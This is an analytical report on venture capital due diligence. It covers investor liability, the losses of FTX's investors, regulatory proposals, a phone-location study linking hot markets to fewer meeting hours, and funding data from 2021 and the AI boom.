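People outside the fund have no contract with it to enforce. A 1994 Supreme Court decision bars private plaintiffs from using the main federal securities fraud provision against someone who merely helped another person's fraud. Most states allow similar claims under their own law, but the plaintiff must prove that the investor actually knew about the fraud and gave it substantial help, not just that a competent check would have uncovered it.

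The knowledge requirement may even discourage checking, because an investor who looks closely and finds something suspicious then has the knowledge a plaintiff would need to prove. Some courts count deliberately ignoring clear warning signs as knowledge, which reduces the advantage of not looking but doesn't remove it.

Outsiders can also sue over careless false statements, under a claim called negligent misrepresentation. Aran and Packin imagine a venture firm that publicly endorses an AI startup's financial forecasts without verifying them. Other investors who relied on the endorsement might have a claim, but they would usually have to show that the firm meant to guide them in particular and that it stated facts instead of expressing general enthusiasm.

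Venture firms do get sued, though. In *A Fresh Look at VC Litigation*, Cable and Strauss (2026) searched court dockets and questioned the conventional wisdom that such lawsuits are rare. About 25% of the active venture firms in their sample were involved in at least one between 2014 and mid-2025, according to their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026). The number of lawsuits roughly followed the amount of venture activity, and larger firms were more likely to face one, which suggests that plaintiffs target firms with money. If a firm expects to be a target however carefully it investigates startups, it has little legal reason to investigate them more.

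Misled investors may also choose not to sue founders. *Unicorn Shareholder Suits* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) suggests that venture investors may hold back to protect their reputation among founders. When Benchmark sued Uber before the company went public, one headline read "What Was Benchmark Thinking?"

### What FTX's investors checked

Aran and Packin's main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised more than $2 billion from investors and collapsed in November 2022 with an estimated $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded Alameda Research, a trading firm whose close ties to the exchange created serious conflicts of interest. FTX lacked proper bookkeeping and security controls, and former team members had already raised concerns about how it handled funds.

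The venture firm Sequoia Capital lost $213.5 million on FTX across two funds, according to The Block's *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless*. Fortune (2022) reported that Sequoia told its limited partners it had run "a rigorous due diligence process". Aran and Packin think the pace of the 2021 market probably led Sequoia to rely on reputation and other investors. Tiger Global, a hedge fund known for investing quickly, hired the consultants Bain & Company to examine FTX and still lost the $38 million it had invested.

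Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, lost its entire $275 million investment in FTX after about eight months of due diligence, so the loss is hard to blame on speed. The due diligence ran from February to October 2021, according to Temasek's *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022), and Temasek sat out a funding round that July because its checks weren't finished. It read FTX's audited accounts, which showed a profit, hired outside lawyers in several countries and commissioned a cybersecurity review. It also asked about FTX's relationship with Alameda and obtained contractually binding assurances.

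Temasek wrote this account after the loss and had good reason to stress how thorough it had been. Still, letting a funding round pass without investing is hard to reconcile with a rushed decision. The checks Temasek describes covered licences, accounts and security. The most important issue turned out to be whether FTX kept customers' money separate from Alameda's, and Temasek relied on FTX's assurance that it did. Comparing customer deposits with what FTX actually held would have been a more direct test.

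Temasek says it is neither feasible nor normal for an investor taking a stake of about 1% to check a company as thoroughly as a buyer of a controlling stake would. This fits the collective action problem better than it fits haste. FTX had many investors, and one with a 1% stake had little power to demand bank and wallet records. Temasek also interviewed other investors as part of its checks, but they may have known as little as it did.

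### Which losses fall outside the fund

Limited partners can reasonably accept a failure like FTX. Sequoia's main FTX stake cost $150 million, less than 3% of the capital committed to the fund that held it. Aran and Packin report that the fund had gained about $7.5 billion on other companies. Temasek's loss was 0.09% of its portfolio. In June 2023, Sequoia's Alfred Lin said that the firm "probably would have made the investment again", according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Tremendous' *How VCs Could Have Avoided FTX* (2023).

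Aran and Packin accept that light due diligence can be an efficient bargain between general and limited partners. The people who make investment decisions also sometimes share the losses. Temasek says in *Our Chairman's Statement on FTX Internal Review* that it cut the pay of its investment team and senior management even though its review found no misconduct.

Spreading money across many startups protects a fund less if those startups share a weakness. If a fund backs ten AI companies by relying on the same lead investor's unverified judgement, those companies are more likely to fail together than ten that different people examined separately.

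The bargain also leaves out workers, customers and suppliers. Aran and Packin argue that these groups treat a well-known investor as a sign that someone has checked the company. They cite a randomised field experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which startups with top investors attracted significantly more interest from job seekers, and research by Hsu showing that founders accept lower valuations from reputable investors. Both results show that an investor's name has value, but neither shows what outsiders believe about due diligence. A job seeker may simply expect a startup with a top investor to raise more money.

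Some FTX employees who had moved for their jobs suddenly faced severe financial hardship, and customers could not withdraw their money. The court-approved bankruptcy plan allows for eventual repayments of up to $16.5 billion, but fees in the first seven months alone came to $200 million, leaving less for creditors. Several government agencies also spent public money investigating.

FTX is an extreme case because it held customers' money, which most AI startups don't. When a typical AI software company's product turns out not to work, its employees lose their jobs and the value of their shares, and its customers lose prepaid fees and the months they spent adopting it. These losses are real but much smaller than those FTX caused. An AI product that assesses patients or handles payments could do far more damage. Aran and Packin do not estimate how much of this harm better checks would prevent,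 or what slower funding would cost. Their case for more checking is therefore strongest for companies that could badly hurt outsiders, and fairly weak for ordinary business software.

### What US regulators have done

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in January 2022 that some private fund managers had not investigated investments as their own policies required. After FTX collapsed, the SEC asked the exchange's investors whether they had due diligence procedures and had followed them. It made the due diligence of private equity and venture managers one of its examination priorities for 2024. In all three cases, the SEC measured managers against their own policies or statements, so a firm that commits to little due diligence faces little risk from this scrutiny.

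The SEC also adopted broader rules for private fund managers, on matters such as preferential treatment of some investors, but a federal appeals court struck them down in June 2024. According to Aran and Packin, the SEC still leaves managers to decide what counts as reasonable due diligence.

The Department of Justice has gone furthest in pursuing investors, and it has done so in healthcare. In 2019, a private equity firm, a pharmacy it owned and two executives agreed to pay $21.36 million to settle allegations of illegal kickbacks. The department argued that the firm had substantial control over the pharmacy. A venture investor with a small stake would not have that control. In February 2024, a senior official said the department would "not hesitate" to pursue investors, including venture firms, for their part in defrauding the government. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 crackdown on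 deceptive AI claims targeted the companies making the claims, not their investors.

The August 2025 amended complaint in *In re FTX Cryptocurrency Exchange Collapse Litigation* names eight US investment firms as defendants, including Sequoia, Tiger Global, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm. Three months earlier, the judge had dismissed 12 of the 14 claims against celebrities who promoted FTX, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tom Brady, Larry David, Gisele Bundchen and Other Celebrities Partially Let Off* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* reports that those claims failed largely because the plaintiffs had not shown fraudulent intent or actual knowledge, though the judge let them try again. The ruling did not cover the investment firms, but plaintiffs who accuse an investor of aiding fraud also have to prove knowledge.

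### Three proposals and the objections to them

Aran and Packin first propose that the SEC publish non-binding guidance on reasonable due diligence, and that the industry write a voluntary code. Both would cover financial statements, internal controls, legal compliance and founders' backgrounds, with stricter checks for riskier businesses. An investor could then ask awkward questions without offending anyone, because every other investor would ask them too.

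The code works only if nearly every investor follows it. A firm that ignores it can still close first, and founders in a hurry will know which firms do. Aran and Packin describe a race that no investor can safely leave unless others do too, yet they rely mostly on investors choosing to slow down. Bouvard and Lee favour mandatory standards for this reason.

Aran and Packin reject strict mandates because investors might just tick boxes, avoid unproven science and unusual founders, or lose deals to investors the rules don't cover. They add that lawmakers often overreact after a crisis and leave unsuitable rules in place for years. Pollman (2024), in *Adventure Capital*, similarly considers private contracts a good fit for startups but accepts that they leave social costs that are hard to address.

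Supporters of light regulation also point to Germany's Neuer Markt and London's AIM, stock markets for young companies that suffered widespread fraud despite formal disclosure rules. The comparison is loose, since rules on what a listed company must publish are quite different from rules on what a private investor must check. (Aran and Packin also say that both markets collapsed, but AIM is still open.)

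A narrower requirement might avoid some of these problems. Aran and Packin suggest independent audits for large late-stage startups and those that handle consumers' money. But FTX already had audited accounts, and its customers are now suing two audit firms. An audit requirement would help only if it made auditors confirm that the startup actually held its customers' money.

The second proposal is to prosecute or sue investors only in the worst cases, involving fraud or gross negligence. A few such cases might frighten firms into keeping better records without burdening honest ones much. However, the SEC has limited staff. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which makes it harder for the SEC to set new standards case by case. Cable and Strauss would hold venture firms liable only if they control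 a startup or take part in the wrongdoing. Under either approach, an investor who merely skipped a technical test would almost certainly face no penalty.

Finally, Aran and Packin want investors to use software that looks for anomalies in accounts, searches court records and, with the startup's permission, monitors its cash after the investment. Cheaper checks would reduce the temptation to rely on others. But they warn that smaller funds may be unable to afford the best tools and that investors may trust the tools too much. Founders can also use AI to produce a pitch deck, a working website and fake usage data in a single afternoon.

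## Phone location data: hours spent with startups in hot and cool markets

Few investors record how long they spend on due diligence, and an investor who cut it short has little reason to say so. Fu and Taylor therefore used location data from mobile phones. For about 22,000 US deals between January 2018 and January 2023, they estimated how many hours the lead investor's staff and the startup's staff spent at each other's offices before the investment. They compared those hours with how hot the market was and how the startups performed afterwards. The detailed figures come from their November 2024 draft, and the abstract of the 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research version reports the same main results.

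### From phone signals to meeting hours

A smartphone records its position every five to ten minutes and shares it with apps that have permission to use it. The company that supplied the data collects these positions from hundreds of apps and says it covers roughly 80% of US smartphones. The data contain no names, so Fu and Taylor inferred who worked where. They treated a phone as an employee's if it was within 200 metres of a venture firm's office on at least five working days a month, in two different months. They discarded phones that passed this test at more than five companies, since those probably belonged to people such as delivery workers. They identified startup employees the same way.

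Fu and Taylor count a possible meeting when an investor's phone stays within 200 metres of the startup's office for at least ten minutes, or the reverse. They dropped stays of more than five hours and investors who seemed to visit more than ten times in a month, because those people were probably there for another reason. When several colleagues visited on the same day, only the longest stay counted. So if two partners visit a startup on the same day for 90 and 60 minutes, and its founder later spends two hours at their office, the total is three and a half hours. The count covers the 18 months before the investment.

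The deals come from PitchBook, a database of private-company financings. Fu and Taylor kept only lead investors who were new to each company, because an existing shareholder might be visiting about its previous investment instead of the next one.

PitchBook sorts startups into seven broad industries, so AI companies are mixed in with the rest of information technology. The sample ends about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it covers the 2021 boom and the slump that followed, but almost none of the generative AI boom.

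### Why 95% of deals show no meeting

The phones recorded a meeting in only 1,015 of the 21,655 deals. In those deals, recorded meeting time averaged 32 hours, about a quarter of the 118 hours that investors reported in the 2015–16 survey. A few very high totals raise the 32-hour average, and the median was only 4.3 hours.

Some of the zeros are probably correct, because investors sometimes make pre-emptive offers without visiting. In other cases the two sides met by video or in a restaurant, or nobody's phone was running the right app. Fu and Taylor argue that a zero is still informative, because if every meeting has a similar chance of being recorded, deals with no recorded meetings probably had fewer meetings. They leave the zeros out when they study why investors spend more or less time, and mostly include them when they study outcomes.

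The deals with a recorded meeting are also unusually local. The median distance between the investor's and startup's offices was 2.5 kilometres, compared with 707 kilometres across all deals, and in a quarter of the deals with a recorded meeting, the offices were less than about 800 metres apart. Investors naturally visit neighbours more often, but at that distance, having lunch near the startup's office or visiting another company in the same building can also look like due diligence.

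*How Does Active Involvement Benefit Investors?* (Fu, 2025) uses the same phone data to study how investors help companies after investing. It counts only stays of at least 30 minutes and includes a separate test that excludes shared buildings. Raising the minimum stay to 30 or even 60 minutes hardly changes Fu and Taylor's main result on outcomes, which suggests that short errands don't explain it.

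The totals also look plausible compared with surveys. In the phone data, startups met fewer than ten investors in 56% of funding rounds, and 57% of founders said the same in a 2017 survey by the venture firm First Round Capital. The average investor in the phone data met 60 startups per investment and the median investor met 14, while the 2015–16 survey gave an average of 28. This suggests that falsely detected meetings and missed meetings roughly balance overall, but the count for a particular deal could still be badly wrong.

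### Hot markets

When investors made more deals, they spent less time with each startup. Fu and Taylor compared the number of deals in each quarter with the median meeting time among deals with a recorded meeting. Meeting time was especially low from the second quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2022, after deal numbers had surged. It rose sharply in the third quarter of 2022, after deal numbers had crashed.

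The strength of this relationship depends on the method. Much of the work on a deal happens in the quarter before it closes, so Fu and Taylor also shifted the deal count by one quarter. In the table, −100% would mean that deals and meeting time always moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0% would mean that they were unrelated.

| Comparison of meeting time and deal numbers | All quarters | From 2021 |
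|---|---|---|
| Levels, same quarter | −33% | −62% |
| Levels, deal count shifted one quarter | −45% | −85% |
| Quarterly changes, same quarter | −6% | −6% |
| Quarterly changes, deal count shifted one quarter | −66% | −84% |

Fu and Taylor summarise the range as −33% to −85%, which leaves out the two correlations of −6%. The shift is reasonable, but the result for quarterly changes depends entirely on it. The strongest figures also come from only about eight quarters, which included one boom and one slump. Many investors had moved to video calls during the pandemic, so fewer hours in person may not mean fewer hours in total.

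### Rivals, hot sectors and busy investors

Comparing individual deals from the same month avoids some of these problems, because the pandemic and market-wide conditions affect them all. Fu and Taylor counted how many other venture firms met each startup per month, leaving out its existing investors. Among deals at the same stage and in the same industry and month, startups that met twice as many other firms had, on average, 13% fewer hours of meetings with their eventual lead investor. At that rate, a startup at the sample's upper quartile, with 6.5 other firms a month, would get about a third less of the lead's time than one at the lower quartile, with 0.9.

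This is the most direct evidence that competition shortens due diligence, but it is fragile. The 13% figure comes from a calculation that adjusts for the distance between the offices. When Fu and Taylor adjust for how busy the investor is instead, doubling the number of rivals is associated with only 4% to 10% fewer hours. In three of the five versions of that calculation, the association could easily be due to chance.

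The method of counting rivals may also create part of the relation. The monthly rate covers the period from the investor's first meeting to the investment, up to 18 months. Suppose a startup meets six rivals, all in the last two months before the round closes. An investor who arrived two months before closing faces a rate of three rivals a month, while one who arrived a year before faces a rate of half a rival a month and has had ten more months to hold meetings. Investors with higher rates may therefore have spent fewer hours with startups partly because they had known them for less time, whether or not they feared losing the deal.

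A second measure avoids that problem by comparing the number of deals in a startup's industry and stage that year with the average of the previous two years. In a sector one standard deviation hotter (about 39 percentage points more deals relative to that average), investors spent 15% to 34% fewer hours with each startup across five versions of the analysis. The evidence is statistically weak in two of the five, including the one that gives 34%.

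When investors were short of staff, they also spent less time with startups. Doubling the number of deals per investment professional is associated with 22% fewer hours, and this association holds up better than the one with the number of rivals when both are included in the same analysis. Fu and Taylor's results can't fully separate the fear of losing a deal from a lack of time or from founders' power to demand a quick decision. If lack of time is the main cause, an investor might cut a technical check short even when no rival is bidding.

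Distance matters more than any of these factors. Investors twice as far from a startup spend about 35% fewer hours meeting with it, although they may replace some visits with calls. The number of rivals and the investor's workload together explain less than 3% of the variation in meeting hours between deals.

Meeting hours are also a poor guide to technical due diligence. They include an afternoon that a partner spends listening to the founders, but not a week that an engineer spends testing the startup's model from home. Fu and Taylor's measure tracks all due diligence only if investors cut meetings, reference calls and expert reviews in proportion. In a rushed AI round, investors might keep the founder meetings but skip the engineer's tests, and the phone data would then understate how much due diligence they had cut.

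### Which investors spend less time

Differences between types of investor fit the reputation that some large funds had for moving fast:

| Type of investor | Deals | Median deal size, $ million | Share of deals with a recorded meeting | Average hours in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital firms | 11,360 | 5.4 | 4.9% | 35 |
| Accelerators and incubators | 6,314 | 0.1 | 4.6% | 30 |
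| Growth investors | 1,136 | 28.0 | 3.6% | 13 |
| Corporate venture funds | 689 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 25 |
| Private equity and buyout firms | 681 | 32.0 | 4.6% | 43 |
| Asset managers | 268 | 55.7 | 3.7% | 14 |

Asset managers, a group that includes the mutual fund company T. Rowe Price and Tiger Global, spent less than half as many hours with startups as venture firms did, though their deals were about ten times as large. That figure is based on only ten deals (3.7% of 268). The figure for growth investors is based on about 41 deals and is a little more reliable. These investors mostly buy into older companies, where they can learn more from accounts and contracts and may need fewer meetings. But buyout firms also invest in large deals, and they spent the most time.

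A startup's stage makes little difference in the phone data, although the 2015–16 survey found far more due diligence at late-stage firms. Fu and Taylor suggest that both findings can be true, because most of the extra work investors do as a company grows doesn't involve visits.

The phone location data do match the survey results for California. Californian investors had a recorded meeting in 2% of deals, compared with 8% for New York investors. When they did meet a startup, Californian investors spent an average of 17 hours with it, compared with 27 hours for New York investors.

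Firms that manage more money spent less time on each deal. Firms with a higher exit rate, meaning that a larger share of their investments ended in a sale or a stock market listing, spent more time. The exit rate was measured at the end of the period and covers a firm's whole record, so the extra due diligence may not have caused the success. Successful firms may instead have been able to afford more staff.

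### A model of how much to learn

To work out the possible harm from the lost hours, Fu and Taylor use a model with one investor and one startup. The investor starts with a rough idea of how much value an investment would create, and can do due diligence to learn more before deciding how much to put in. The precision of the investor's information is one divided by the variance of the likely error, so a higher number means better information. The first impression has precision ν₀ and due diligence adds τ, for a total of ν₀ + τ. If due diligence has a greater downside, for instance because a rival may take the deal, the investor chooses a lower τ.

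In the model, each extra dollar invested adds less value than the one before. Suppose a startup's value rises by four times the square root of the investment, with both in millions of dollars. An investor who knows this puts in $4 million, because any further dollar would add less than a dollar of value. The startup's value rises by $8 million, for a net gain of $4 million. An investor who thinks the multiple is two instead of four puts in only $1 million, for a net gain of $3 million. One who thinks it is eight puts in $16 million, which raises the value by $16 million, for a net gain of zero.

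The marginal product of capital, or MPK, is the value that the last dollar invested creates. It is 1 for the investor who judged the startup correctly, 2 for the one who invested too little and 0.5 for the one who invested too much. More generally, MPK is the startup's true quality divided by the investor's estimate of it. The further MPKs are spread around 1, the more money has gone to the wrong companies or in the wrong amounts. Fu and Taylor's central result is a formula for that spread:

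Var(log MPK) = 1/(ν₀ + τ)

For an investor with ν₀ = 1 whose usual due diligence adds τ = 3, the variance is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If pressure from rivals cuts τ to 1, the variance doubles to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The chance that the last dollar creates less than 50 cents of value rises from 13% to 27%, and the chance that it creates more than $2 from 5% to 9%.

In the model, the average MPK is 1 whatever the investor does, because the investor correctly allows for how little is known, and deals that got too much money balance those that got too little. The typical deal gets worse, as the median MPK falls from 0.88 to 0.78, but a few better deals make up the difference.

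That balance depends on investors being unbiased. If everyone in a boom overestimates every startup by 25%, the average MPK falls to 0.8. Due diligence would then be worth more than the model implies, provided it corrected the optimism. The model also treats due diligence as a noisy measurement that founders don't distort, for example by rigging a demonstration. It therefore suits a young market with unpredictable customers better than a startup that is lying about its technology.

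### How the companies did afterwards

Fu and Taylor estimate MPK from the rise in a startup's valuation by the next round, adjusted for the stock market and divided by the amount invested. Suppose a startup is worth $20 million before it raises $5 million, and $45 million before the following round. If shares in its industry rose 12.5% in between, the adjusted later valuation is $40 million. The rise is therefore $20 million, and dividing by the $5 million invested gives a ratio of 4, close to the sample's median of 4.3. In the model, this ratio is a fixed multiple of MPK, so they can use it to compare deals.

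Deals with less due diligence had more dispersed results, as the model predicts. Across all deals, the relation is statistically significant in four of five versions of the analysis, but not in the strictest, which compares deals at the same stage and in the same industry and month. Fu and Taylor also varied the rules for identifying meetings in 14 ways and found a relation in the same direction every time. It was more than three times as strong when they counted only meetings at the investor's office.

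The effect looks small. An increase of one standard deviation in due diligence is associated with a fall in the volatility of returns from 91% to 89%. Fu and Taylor point out that a startup's valuation also changes because of events no investor could foresee, and that errors in the phone data make any relation look weaker than it is. Both points are fair, but they mean that the claim of a large effect relies heavily on the model.

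These findings don't prove that skipping due diligence caused the wider spread in results. Some startups are harder to judge than others, but that should produce the opposite of what Fu and Taylor found. Investors should check those startups more, and their results should vary more, so more due diligence would go with more dispersion. A more serious possibility is that hot deals involve riskier companies, whose results would have varied just as much after a thorough check.

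In 11 of 15 versions of their analysis, Fu and Taylor found no significant relation between due diligence, measured in meeting hours, and the average return. In the other four, less due diligence went with higher average returns. They suggest that cautious investors put too little money into companies they know little about, so each dollar earns more. They found no sign that investors who skipped due diligence tended to overspend on bad companies.

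This is the main evidence against the idea that hurried investors lose money, but Fu and Taylor could calculate a return for only about a quarter of the deals, mostly because valuations were missing. A startup that failed without raising another round is usually left out. Counting such startups as worthless gave similar results, but that test covered only deals at least three years old by 2023, which excludes the deals of 2021, when due diligence was lightest. The returns also depend on the next round's valuation, which is a price another investor agreed to, perhaps just as quickly.

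Research on busy investors is less reassuring. Abuzov's *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance*, whose abstract appears in Lewis's *Investing Opportunities* (2025), looks at investments that venture capitalists made while they were also taking another company public. The startups they funded in those periods were 9% less likely to be sold or go public. This measure counts startups that failed, which are mostly left out when success is measured by the step-up to the next round.

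Randomly assigning due diligence to startups would be the best way to find out what it does. *The broader role of venture capital due diligence* (Gonzalez-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues, 2025) comes close, using about 2,000 applicants to a UK seed fund that assigned reviewers at random. Among applicants the fund turned down, due diligence led to faster growth over two years but also to more closures, apparently because founders learned from the process. This is good evidence that due diligence affects startups, but it can't show whether due diligence helps investors choose better ones.

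### What more hours would be worth

Fu and Taylor also use the model to put a price on due diligence. They compare the value an investor creates with the value that the same investor would create with perfect knowledge of the startup. As a share of the amount invested, the average loss from not knowing is

1 + ((1 − θ)/θ) × exp(μ/(1 − θ) + σ²/(2(1 − θ)²)) − (1/θ) × exp(μ + σ²/2).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of log MPK, and θ describes how quickly extra money loses its effect (it was ½ in the square-root example). Fu and Taylor estimate θ at 0.21, μ at −0.06 and σ² at 0.54, which gives a loss of about 50% of the amount invested. Doubling the hours of due diligence lowers σ² to about 0.49 and the loss to about 44%, so the extra hours are worth about 6% of the investment. Other assumptions give values from 2.5% to nearly 20%.

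The 6% figure is probably too high a starting point because it comes from a comparison of deals that doesn't adjust for month, industry or stage. When Fu and Taylor adjust for these, the relation between due diligence and dispersion is about half as strong, and the same formula gives roughly 3%.

Even at 6%, an investor may reasonably skip the work. On a $3 million deal, 6% is $180,000, or about $1,525 for each of 118 extra hours. The founders and earlier shareholders own most of the company, so they would receive much of that. If the investor's share were a fifth, the investor would earn about $305 an hour.

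The extra hours also give rivals more time to win the deal. If the deal is worth 60% of the amount invested to whoever makes it, an additional one-in-ten chance of losing it would cancel the 6% gain. That risk hardly matters for the economy, because the startup still gets its money from the faster investor. Fu and Taylor therefore suggest that competition may keep due diligence below the best level for society. They calculate that doubling due diligence across the $166 billion of US venture investment in 2023 would create about $10 billion of extra value, before subtracting the cost of the investors' time.

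## Market records: how fast funds and startups moved in 2021 and in the AI boom

Fu and Taylor's phone data miss most of the AI boom. Market databases run to late 2026 and cover many more deals, but they record money, rounds and dates, not hours of due diligence. Some of these measures are much better evidence of how much investors checked than others.

### Thin checks in 2021 and their return in 2022

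US investors made about 19,700 venture deals in 2021, 39% more than in 2020, and invested twice as much, according to the second-quarter *Venture Monitor* from PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Venture firms rarely hire that fast, so each investor probably handled more deals.

The technology news site The Information reported in *The Dark Side of the Funding Boom* that investors were "scrimping on due diligence" and that lawyers were so busy they turned clients away. Eric Bahn, co-founder of the seed investor Hustle Fund, said the pace felt unsustainable. Investors may therefore have cut back on due diligence partly because they were exhausted, as well as because they feared losing deals.

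A year later, The Information reported in *VC Due Diligence Returns* that investors were taking longer to close deals and vetting startups more thoroughly because they no longer had to rush to beat competitors. In spring 2022, Insight Partners, a large New York investment firm, signed a term sheet to lead the seed round of Duplo, a Nigerian financial software startup, then withdrew after making reference checks. Such withdrawals had been almost unheard of in 2021, though investors had the same legal right to withdraw. Checks made after the term sheet may therefore offer little protection in a hot market.

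Falling prices could also explain some of the withdrawals. An investor who agreed to a high valuation in March might have wanted to get out by June and used a lukewarm reference as an excuse. Investors also had good reason in 2022 to tell reporters (and their limited partners) how careful they had become. Matt Turck of the venture firm FirstMark Capital called the return of due diligence "really refreshing". But the phone data show the same change and don't depend on anyone's account, so the change was probably real.

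Of these measures, days to close is the nearest to the time available for due diligence. Databases usually record when a round closed but not when the investor first met the founders, so the usual figure is still the 83 days from the 2015–16 survey. A short close also doesn't prove that the due diligence was thin. A firm that could spare three people full-time could complete that survey's average of 118 hours of due diligence within a week.

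Investments made in 2021 have mostly lost value since. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports that companies that last raised money in 2021 now trade at a 59.1% discount when existing shareholders sell. This is weak evidence about due diligence, because an investor who checked a company thoroughly but overpaid would also have lost money.

### How quickly funds invest

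Walker (2025), in *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less*, measured how quickly more than 2,000 US funds invested their money. The data came from Carta, which sells software that startups and venture funds use to manage their shares and accounts. In normal years such as 2017 and 2018, the median fund invested about 20% of its capital a year. Funds that started in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% within two years, one and a half times the normal pace. Funds from 2022 to 2024 were much slower, and even those from 2025 weren't matching the pace of 2021.

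The headline of Walker's article doesn't follow from these figures. The pace of investing depends on the number and size of a fund's deals, and neither shows how long the fund spent on each. A $100 million fund that invests $20 million a year can back ten companies or four. With four, the partners have two and a half times as long for each.

Funds can also invest slowly for reasons other than careful checking. A fund that bids for ten AI startups and loses eight will invest slowly even if it decides on each one in two days. Tough competition could therefore slow the typical fund's investing while also reducing its due diligence.

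Other funds may be making their money last because they doubt they can raise more. Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures says in the *Venture Monitor* that popular managers close new funds very quickly, while others find raising one "incredibly hard", even with solid results on paper.

The pace of investing is better evidence about 2021, when it was unusually high. If the increase came entirely from each investor doing more deals, each would have handled 50% more. At the rate Fu and Taylor found, that would be associated with about 14% fewer hours of meetings per deal, which is far too small a reduction on its own to turn months of checking into days.

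Two more reasons call for caution about the AI boom. Walker published in December 2025, when funds started that year were at most a year old, so nobody could yet compare their first two years with those of the 2021 funds. A median also describes the typical fund, so it would hardly change if one fund in twenty was deciding on AI deals over a weekend.

### The gap between a startup's rounds

AI startups raise their next round sooner than other startups do. In 2025, the median US software startup raised its Series A 2.2 years after its seed round and its Series B 2.7 years after its Series A, according to *Planning to Raise VC Every 18 Months Is Planning to Fail* (Walker, 2025). For AI startups, the gaps were 1.9 and 2.2 years. These figures exclude bridge rounds, which are small top-ups between main rounds.

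Faster due diligence can explain only part of this. Investors that specialise in software took an average of 59 days to close a deal in the 2015–16 survey. Even if AI investors had closed their deals instantly, the time saved would account for about half of the difference at Series A and a third at Series B. The rest must come from what happens before a deal starts, for instance because AI startups grow faster, spend more on computing or get more unsolicited offers.

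The time between funding rounds affects how much an investor can check. Six months after its seed round, a startup that sells annual contracts has hardly any customers who have had to decide whether to renew, so an investor can phone every customer and still not learn whether they will stay. After two years, many customers will have made that decision at least once.

Walker (2025), in *Ignore Headlines About Startups Raising A Rounds in Six Months*, looked at more than 3,000 startups and found that only 15% of those that raised a Series A in 2025 did so within a year of their seed round. Another 24% took between one and a half and two years, and 39% took at least three. These figures cover all industries, so the share that raised within a year is probably higher among AI startups.

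The median gap between rounds has since started to fall. Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, analyzed 9,843 rounds and found that the gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years in the last quarter of 2025, back within the 18 to 24 months that advisers traditionally tell founders to expect. By mid-2026, PitchBook-NVCA also reported shorter gaps, especially for AI companies. The law firm Fenwick (2026) described fundraising timelines in early 2026 as still long by historical standards, which is consistent with a recent fall from a high level.

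But the median can fall without any startup raising money faster. Suppose five startups raise a Series A 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 years after their seed rounds, so the median is 2 years. If investors had not funded the two slowest, the median would be 1.5 years, although the other three raised no sooner. Something like this may be happening, since Walker observes that investors seem to prefer new AI startups to companies that raised their seed round four years ago.

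### Larger Series A rounds, but not more of them

US startups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds from January to October 2026, 60% more than in the same months of 2025. Chittum (2026) takes these figures from Crunchbase, a startup funding database, in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren't getting more chances*. The number of Series A rounds of at least $1 million averaged 1,200 a year from 2023 to 2025, and the 2026 number has stayed within about 100 of that average.

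In 2021, the number of deals jumped along with the money, and investors had both more rivals and more work. At Series A in 2026, far more money is going into about the same number of companies, so investors probably face stiffer competition for each one without having more deals to process. They should be checking more carefully now if overwork was the main reason for thin due diligence in 2021, but they may be checking even less if the main reason was fear of losing the deal. Crunchbase's figures aren't enough to tell which it was.

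The evidence is less clear for younger companies. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record of more than 10,000. Investors at that stage may well be as busy as they were in 2021.

Larger rounds don't necessarily mean lower standards either. Roseanne Wincek, co-founder of the early-stage investor Renegade Partners, told Chittum that a startup once needed $1 million of annual recurring revenue to raise a Series A and now needs about that much for a decent seed round. Investors can call customers and read contracts when a company has revenue, so in one respect they have more to check than they used to.

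Wincek makes an exception for founders with outstanding CVs, who raise very large rounds "with a deck and nothing else". The usual technical due diligence is impossible in those rounds because there is no product to test. An investor can only judge the people and their previous research, which someone who knows the field can do quickly. A fast decision may therefore skip very little due diligence, though the investor takes a much bigger gamble.

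### Whether great speed is confined to a few companies

Most of the money in the AI boom has gone to a small number of very large rounds. PitchBook-NVCA's annual figures for the US show how far this has gone:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested, $ billion | 358.6 | 236.6 | 166.2 | 215.2 | 319.2 | 412.7 |
| Estimated number of deals | 19,699 | 18,303 | 15,475 | 15,407 | 16,348 | 9,646 |
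| Number of AI deals | 5,248 | 5,220 | 4,965 | 5,840 | 6,827 | 3,258 |
| AI companies' share of the money | 34% | 36% | 42% | 54% | 65% | 86% |

In the first half of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of the money raised. Smaller rounds raised $51.4 billion, an annual rate of about $103 billion, compared with roughly $94 billion in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025. So the money available to startups raising less than $100 million, which is nearly all of them, has barely changed during the most extreme part of the boom.

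Carta's records, which include few of the giant rounds, show the same pattern. Carta's *State of Private Markets* for 2025 reports 4,859 new rounds, the fewest in at least six years and 41% below 2021. In the first quarter of 2026, the median Series A valuation was $300 million for startups building their own foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and $55 million for startups outside AI, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026).

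*The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that companies now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time than they used to, but with 74% more capital. A company that would once have taken ten years now takes two, so its investors have a fifth as much history to examine, and each successive round gives the next investor less new evidence.

On these figures, only a small minority of startups seem to raise money extremely quickly. Those startups receive most of the money, though, so fast rounds may well account for most of the dollars invested. This is only an inference, because none of these sources reports how many days the large rounds took to close.

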